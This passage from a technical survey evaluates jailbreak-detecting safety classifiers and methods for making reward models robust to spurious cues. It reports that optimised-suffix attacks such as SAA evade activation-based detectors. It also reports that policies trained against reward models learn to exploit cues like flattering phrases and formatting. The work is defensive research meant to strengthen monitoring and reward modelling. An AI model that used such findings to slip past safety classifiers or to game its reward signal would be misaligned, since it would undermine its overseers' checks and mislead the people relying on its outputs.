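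*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, on four language models and twelve families of jailbreak. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored benign and malicious prompts. On Llama-3, it had an AUC of 0.918 for SAA, an attack that wraps a request in a template and adds an optimised suffix, but it caught only 0.2% of SAA prompts with a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts. A small change in the threshold can also greatly change the detection rate. On Llama-2, where the AUC was 0.942, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts when it flagged 5.4% of benign prompts, and all SAA prompts when it flagged 7.6% of benign ones.

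Their linear probe, trained on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts, is closest to the classifiers discussed here. The table shows the probe's results averaged over the twelve families, with thresholds set on real user prompts.

| Language model | AUC | Attacks caught, 5% false-alarm target | Attacks caught, 1% false-alarm target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
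| Mistral | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The 41.6% on Llama-3 was the highest detection rate of any of the four internal detectors at the 1% target.

The choice of benign prompts for setting the threshold also matters. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on 200 curated instructions, aiming for 5% false alarms, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real user prompts and the probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8%. On Vicuna, the probe seemed to catch 76.5% of attacks with the curated threshold, but only 40.3% after they reset the threshold on real user prompts.

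Repeated requests can also inflate results. All 500 SAA prompts in the original test data contained the same request with different suffixes, so together they provide little more evidence about harmful content than one prompt would. Tehabsim and colleagues built a new set with 850 different requests in the same template. MTK's AUC fell from 0.918 to 0.851 on Llama-3 and from 0.850 to 0.745 on Vicuna, but hardly changed on Llama-2 (0.942 to 0.940) or Mistral (0.981 to 0.978). The new set reused the old suffixes without optimising them for the new requests, so the greater variety of requests may not be the only reason for the two falls.

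In the same experiment, adding the attack's suffix cut the share of the 850 prompts that MTK caught from 93.5% to 11.2% on Llama-2 and from 96.9% to 0.7% on Llama-3.

### A protocol for testing the anchor penalty

The best data for testing the penalty have a crossed design that includes plain prompts and a dozen or more attack styles. *SoK* (2025) describes JailbreakDB, a possible second corpus with 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 benign prompts from 14. Its source labels mix datasets, collections and attack methods, and many of its sources probably contain only one class, so it would be more useful for finding attacks to hold out than for fitting the penalty.

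A test could proceed as follows:

1. Group sources that share requests, authors or an attack method, and remove duplicates. Treat each group as one source when holding data out.
2. In an outer loop, hold out one source at a time. If the same requests appear in several styles, also exclude the test requests from training. Otherwise the classifier may recognise a familiar request in a new style.
3. In an inner loop, hold out each remaining source in turn to choose γ and the ridge strength λ. Choose the activation layer and the scaling of the features without the outer source as well. Then refit on all the remaining sources.
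4. Set each classifier's threshold on benign traffic that resembles real use and appears nowhere else in the experiment. Measure the false-alarm rate on a second, separate sample of that traffic.
5. Repeat everything at γ = 1, choosing λ afresh, so that both classifiers benefit from the same amount of tuning.
6. Repeat everything with shuffled source labels as a placebo.
7. Report the results for every held-out source, as well as their average and the loss of accuracy on familiar data.

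With twelve sources, the inner loops require 132 fits for every combination of γ and λ, which is cheap for a least-squares probe.

Austin and colleagues found that changes in class balance can also bias the inner loop towards weak regularisation, and they recommend removing training examples to keep the balance constant. In a crossed dataset, leaving out a source with equal numbers of both labels does not change the balance, so no examples need to be removed.

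#### Thresholds and benign prompts

The developer should not set the threshold on the held-out source, because nobody has labelled examples of a new attack when it first appears. Fomin's best thresholds for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so setting the threshold separately for each source would hide a large part of the problem. The benign sample also has to be large enough to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. With 200 prompts and a 5% target false-alarm rate, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. With 10,000 prompts and a 1% target, it is about 0.1 points.

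If a held-out source contains only attacks, the developer needs benign prompts from elsewhere to compute AUC. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) ranked the attacks from each of nine held-out datasets against one shared pool of benign prompts. This makes results comparable across datasets, but a classifier can score well only by recognising that the attacks are written in an unusual style. A developer testing the anchor penalty should therefore also report how well the classifier separates harmful from benign prompts within the held-out style, and how many of that style's benign prompts it flags.

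#### Placebos and rival methods

The developer creates the placebo by shuffling the source names among prompts with the same label. Each false source then has the same size and share of harmful prompts as the real one, but its prompts come from all the styles. In crossed data, the average features of the false sources differ only by chance. With 400 prompts per source and γ = 5, the penalty then increases the whole loss by about 1% on average for any fixed set of weights, which leaves the best weights almost unchanged. A gain that appears with real source names but not with shuffled ones therefore depends on how the prompts are grouped.

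However, the shuffled penalty barely restrains the probe, so it cannot show whether some other restraint would have worked equally well. The intensive-care study's comparison of anchors also left this question open. A second control is to keep γ = 1 and increase the ridge penalty until accuracy on familiar data is as low as with the anchor penalty. If this improves held-out results as much, the developer does not need source labels.

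The comparison should also include simpler methods. Sim and Park scored each prompt by its position along the line between the average harmful and average benign activations, combining all layers. On familiar benchmarks, this method had a lower AUC than fitted boundaries combined in the same way (0.911 compared with 0.954), but on held-out benchmarks the two had the same AUC (0.889). In *When Benchmarks Lie*, another method based on class averages was 5.8 points less accurate than the fitted probe on held-out data, so whether such methods match fitted ones on held-out data depends on the data or the exact method.

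The method David and Fomin tested may be a stronger competitor. They appended a short instruction asking the language model to classify the message, and trained the probe on the activations at the end of that instruction. Average held-out AUC rose by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. A developer could combine the instruction with an anchor penalty, but the penalty would have to improve on the instruction alone.

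#### Results that would count for or against the method

The number of independent sources limits what a test can establish, however many prompts each source contains. A sign test counts only how many sources improve. For a result to be significant at the usual 5% level, at least 10 of 12 sources must improve, or at least 32 of 48. These thresholds are somewhat optimistic because they treat the sources as independent, although the classifiers share most of their training data.

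The results would support the penalty if the classifier detected a larger share of attacks from most held-out sources than it does at γ = 1, with the same false-alarm rate on real benign traffic. False alarms on benign prompts in the held-out styles should also fall, or at least not rise. The gains should disappear when the source labels are shuffled, and they should be larger than the gains from the stronger ridge penalty.

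The theory predicts that the mean residual of a held-out source will shrink as γ rises from 1, and that the gains will be largest for sources that shift the activations far in directions already present in training. If the gains were just as large for sources that shift the activations in new directions, the guarantee would not explain them, though the penalty might still be useful in practice.

An inner loop that usually chooses γ = 1 would be evidence against anchor regularisation, as would gains that disappear once both classifiers have the same false-alarm rate. An improved average that depends on one source would be weak evidence for it. In David and Fomin's experiment, just telling the Llama model to read carefully raised AUC by more than 7 points on each of two datasets but lowered it by 19 points on a third, so the average barely changed. A rise in AUC without better detection at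 the chosen threshold would have little practical value.

The developer should also repeat the test with several random samples of training prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 random seeds for each language model. On three of the four models, the seed in the released code gave the highest average AUC, and on the fourth it gave the second highest. On Mistral, detection of SAA at the 5% target ranged from 0% to 100% across seeds.

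Replacing 200 of MTK's stored malicious prompts with SAA-style ones raised detection of SAA on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other eleven attack families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who adds a new attack as an anchor source should therefore retest the older sources too.

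Even a clear success would only cover attacks that people had already collected, so the developer also needs a red team to attack the finished classifier.

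## Anchors for reward models trained on preference pairs

A safety classifier learns from labelled prompts, whereas a reward model usually learns from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. An anchor for a reward model must therefore differ between the two responses to affect the fit. An anchor that describes the whole pair, such as the source of the prompt, has no effect at any penalty strength.

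### How a reward model learns from pairs

A developer samples two responses, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x, and a person or another language model picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability that y₁ wins:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other one. The developer then trains the chatbot, called the policy, to produce responses with high scores.

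The likelihood of a preference pair depends only on the difference between the two scores. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, adding any function of the prompt to the reward therefore leaves the likelihood unchanged. This means that pairs contain no information about whether a typical answer to a medical question deserves a higher score than a typical answer to a coding question.

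### Shifts after training

Reward models lose accuracy when the prompts and labelling rules change. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness. The model ranked 79.3% of new HelpSteer3 pairs correctly, but only 61.0% of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. Part of that drop reflects harder or noisier pairs, since a model trained on the Anthropic data reached only 72.6%. The remaining 11.7 points are the loss from training on a different dataset. The two datasets differ in prompts, response length and labelling method, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters most.

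A reward model can make more errors when only the correlation between features changes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets from UltraFeedback, in which each response has separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined the true reward as a weighted sum of the two. When the scores had a correlation of 0.6 in training, accuracy was 67.8% on new pairs with the same correlation and 59.7% on pairs with a negative correlation. When the training scores were uncorrelated, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%.

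The reward model learns from responses by an early version of the chatbot, and training the chatbot to score highly then causes a further shift in its responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that if the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, even unlimited data from the early version generally gives the wrong parameters for the later one. They retrain the reward model on the same pairs, giving more weight to responses that the current chatbot is more likely to write. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model that stood in for people.

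Some of this gain came from another change. Ordinary training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, while the new method updates that reference point at each stage. In single runs, the policy won 59.6% of comparisons with ordinary training, 67.5% with only the reference point updated, and 71.7% with the full method.

Anchor regression would not fully cover the shift caused by training a policy against the reward model. Training makes the policy produce more of the responses that the reward model happens to overrate, so the shift depends on the noise, and the worst-case guarantee excludes such shifts. An anchor might still reduce the reward model's reliance on a cue that the policy would otherwise exploit.

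### Why pair-level anchors have no effect

Suppose the reward is linear, r(x, y) = bᵀφ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a vector of frozen activations. Let D = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), and let L be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if the second does. The score residual is

R = L − σ(Dᵀb).

Swapping the two responses turns D into −D and L into 1 − L. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the new residual is

(1 − L) − (1 − σ(Dᵀb)) = −R.

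The swap leaves the prompt source, the annotator group and the date unchanged. If the developer puts the responses in random order, every pair is equally likely to contribute R or −R, so

E[R | A] = 0

for any anchor A that describes the whole pair. This holds for every b, however badly the reward model does on some source. The penalised part of the loss is therefore always zero, and γ has nothing to multiply. The same argument works for probit residuals, and for squared error with labels of 1 and −1.

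To illustrate the cancellation, suppose a reward model relies on length, and the longer response wins in two coding pairs but loses in two medical pairs.

| Pair | Source | Predicted chance that the preferred response wins | Residual, preferred response first | Residual, preferred response second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | Coding | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | Medical | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
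| 4 | Medical | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The model ranks both coding pairs correctly and both medical pairs wrongly, but the mean residual over the two orders is zero in each source. The prompt source does not change the average of D or L, so the theorem covers only the case of no shift.

The result still holds when annotators favour whichever response comes first. If one annotator group picks the first response 55% of the time, its mean residual is 0.05. But D remains symmetric around zero, so the average prediction is 0.5 for every b, and the penalty only adds a constant to the loss.

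The order of the responses in each pair can hide the cancellation. If each pair appears in only one random order, the sample means differ from zero by chance, and the penalty responds to that noise. Including every pair in both orders prevents this. Many datasets instead list the preferred response first. The residual is then always the probability that the model gives to the rejected response, and its mean is 0.2 for the coding pairs and 0.7 for the medical pairs. The penalty no longer vanishes, but it now targets sources with difficult pairs or careless labels, much as GroupDRO does.

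Prompt sources can still differ in ways that matter for rewards. Le and colleagues found that the preferred response was longer in 59% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs but only 34% of pairs from RAIL, a harmlessness dataset. Testing on a held-out source would expose a reward model that had learned to favour length, but the anchor penalty would not.

### Anchors that change sign with the pair

The penalty works if the anchor changes sign when the responses swap places. Suppose that every pair compares model P with model Q, and let A be 1 if P wrote the first response and −1 if Q did. Swapping the responses changes the sign of both R and A, so their product stays the same and its average need not be zero. The penalised part of the loss becomes

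γ E[RA]² / E[A²].

Suppose that P wrote the preferred responses in pairs 1 and 2 and Q wrote those in pairs 3 and 4. With P's response first, the residuals are 0.1, 0.3, −0.6 and −0.8, which average −0.25. The reward model gives P an average 75% chance of winning, but P wins only half the comparisons. The penalty pushes each model's predicted win rate towards its actual win rate.

With several source models, the anchor has one column per model. A column contains 1 if that model wrote the first response, −1 if it wrote the second, and 0 if it wrote neither or both. The fit should have no intercept, because an intercept does not change sign when the two responses are swapped. K models provide at most K − 1 independent directions. A developer can add directions by using separate columns for coding and medical prompts, but the penalty then depends on the prompt source again.

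#### Pointwise ratings

Rating each response separately also avoids the cancellation. The residual is then the rating minus r(x, y), and there is no second response to cancel it. A reward model that relies on length will then overrate sources with long responses. Sources differ greatly in length. In Le and colleagues' data, the average preferred response has 389 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

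But a reward model can satisfy this penalty without ranking responses any better. It can detect the source from the prompt and add a constant to every score for that source, which makes the mean residual zero without changing which response to a given prompt scores higher. Subtracting each prompt's average from its ratings and scores would prevent this, but the residuals for each prompt would then sum to zero, so the cancellation would return. Ratings are therefore more useful with an anchor that differs between responses to the same prompt, such as the model that wrote the response.

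### Which response-level anchors are exogenous

#### The source model

The source model is exogenous if the developer chooses the models before generating any responses and nobody filters the responses afterwards. Le and colleagues broke the second condition by dropping ties, which selects on the label.

Even an exogenous source model may move the data in an unhelpful direction, because a stronger model usually writes better answers as well as differently styled ones. Let A be 1 if the stronger model wrote the first response and −1 if it wrote the second. Let T be the difference in true quality, which the developer observes through graded preferences, and suppose that

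T = qA + U,

C = T + ε_C,

F = T + A + ε_F.

C is the difference in content as the reward model measures it, and F is the difference in style, such as headings and a confident tone. U and the ε terms are independent standard normal noise. The stronger model raises quality by q, and raises style by 1 more than its quality would explain. With weights c on content and f on style, the anchor loss is

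(1 − c − f)² + c² + f² + γ[q(1 − c − f) − f]².

The table gives the best weight on style.

| Quality gap q | γ = 1 | γ = 5 | γ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

If the two models write equally good answers, the loss is the same as for the earlier two-feature probe, and the penalty removes the reward model's reliance on style. If q is above 1, least squares underrates the stronger model. The penalty corrects this by raising the weight on anything that identifies the stronger model, including its style. A policy that learns to add headings without improving its answers then gains slightly more reward than it would without the penalty.

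The guarantee still holds in every row, but it covers only shifts that move quality and style together in the proportion seen in training. It covers a shift in style alone only when q is 0. A developer should therefore compare models of similar ability, or versions of one model with different style instructions.

#### Random templates

Randomly assigned style instructions come closest to the ideal anchor. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) proposes templates that fix a response's format independently of its content, to be used as an instrumental variable, but does not test the idea. A template probably fails as a strict instrument, since people can like or dislike a format for its own sake, but it can still serve as an anchor.

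A developer can build such data by choosing a template at random for each response, keeping the result even if it reads badly, and using the difference between the two templates as the anchor. This corrects a reward model that values a format more than the annotators do, but it preserves the annotators' own preference for that format. If they choose bullet points 60% of the time when the content is equally good, the penalty pushes the predicted win rate for bullet points towards 60%.

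#### Length

Length is a poor anchor, even though reward models often favour long answers, because it is a property of the response and shares causes with the label. When a question needs a thorough answer, for example, thoroughness makes a response both longer and better.

Penalising length can also have no effect on a linear reward fitted by least squares. If the difference in length is one of the features or a weighted sum of them, the residual is already uncorrelated with it. The anchor part of the loss is therefore zero at γ = 1, and raising γ does not change the coefficients. If the developer instead drew a target length at random before the model wrote, that target would be exogenous, and using it as the anchor could change the coefficients.

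#### Annotator groups

For pointwise ratings, annotator group can serve as an anchor if annotators belonged to their group before they saw the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask specialised questions and also prefer technical answers. Their expertise comes before both the question and the preference, so it can be an anchor unless a platform assigns questions to experts by topic.

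Groups with entirely different prompts cause the same problem as single-class sources. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave reward models the annotator's aim, either helpfulness or harmlessness, as an input. When each aim appeared with only one type of prompt in training, all three models tested had just under 55% accuracy on the combinations of aim and prompt type missing from training. Accuracy on these combinations rose as the researchers mixed the prompt types across aims, as in the crossed design.

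### Causal reward models that need no anchor

Several research groups have tried to make reward models ignore misleading cues without using an outside variable. Their methods differ mainly in what the developer must know beforehand.

Le and colleagues' ANCHOR method, which is unrelated to anchor regression despite its name, penalises changes in a model's internal representations during training. They tested it on reward models that learn from a smaller model's labels. When the models were trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised Llama's accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs from 54.4% to 61.2% but lowered Qwen's from 59.4% to 56.8%.

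#### Invariance to named attributes

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) requires the developer to name the attribute that the reward should ignore, such as length or a flattering phrase. The method sorts responses into bins by that attribute and penalises differences between the bins' score distributions. The penalty applies to the scores of single responses, so it does not cancel out as a pair-level anchor does. It also acts on scores instead of residuals, so it can suppress real differences in quality between long and short answers. A conditional version reduces this problem by comparing preferred responses only with other preferred responses, and rejected responses only with other rejected ones.

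To test the method on flattery, Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. They trained a chatbot with each reward model and sampled 50 answers per test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The basic penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional version to 19.8%.

The conditional version reduced accuracy on one of three review datasets. The models classified reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. On Yelp reviews, both versions reduced the bias and greatly improved accuracy. On IMDB film reviews, the conditional version reduced the bias most, but average accuracy fell from about 74% to 61% on reviews without the concept and to 58% on reviews with it. The basic version raised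 both figures to about 88% but removed less of the bias. A developer would therefore need to test both versions on ordinary data before choosing one.

#### Causal rubrics and augmented pairs

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, reverse the requirement. Someone must name what makes an answer good, and the misleading cues can remain unknown. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

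1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse. The original and the rewritten answer form a new pair with a known preference.
3. The method attaches existing pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, because neither answer is relevant any more.
4. It keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and trains on these together with the original data.

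The ties train the reward model not to decide a comparison on length or polish alone. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and the Bradley–Terry loss, average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 79.1% to 85.5%, and accuracy on its safety questions rose from 69.3% to 84.1%. But on the easier chat questions, Crome was 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary reward model in all six combinations of base model and training loss.

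Srivastava and colleagues also tested a version of Crome that predicts preferences for whole pairs. They used reWordBench, which paraphrases RewardBench questions or adds irrelevant text. Crome beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy still fell by 19.8% from the original benchmark, compared with 21.5% for an earlier augmentation method, so most of the sensitivity to wording remained.

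The results also depend on the model that writes the new answers. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with the open-weight Gemma-3-27B lowered the pairwise version's RewardBench average from 87.8% to 85.2%.

#### Factored representations

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, a method that requires no list of good or bad attributes. It splits a response's representation into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A second network is trained to predict the preference from the other part, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail. Another training term requires the two parts together to be sufficient to reconstruct the original representation, and a further term limits how much information the reward part can hold.

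The table compares CausalRM with an ordinary reward model. For the last two rows, Yang and colleagues retrained the reward models after adding a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of each.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, familiar data | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, other datasets | 83.0% | 85.6% |
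| Dialogue, familiar data | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| Dialogue, other datasets | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Dialogue with the added phrase, familiar data | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Dialogue with the added phrase, other datasets | 53.9% | 61.2% |

Accuracy fell on a few datasets, which the averages don't show. It dropped from 60.2% to 58.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems in the familiar data, and by less than one point on two others.

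Why the method ignores the phrase is less clear. The phrase predicts the preference in the training data, so the objective encourages keeping it in the reward part and removing it from the unused part. Only the limit on information favours dropping it, and that limit applies equally to genuine signs of quality. The model might therefore keep a cue that predicts preferences more reliably or takes less information to encode. CausalRM lacks a record of which differences in style arose independently of quality, and randomly assigning templates would add one to the training data.
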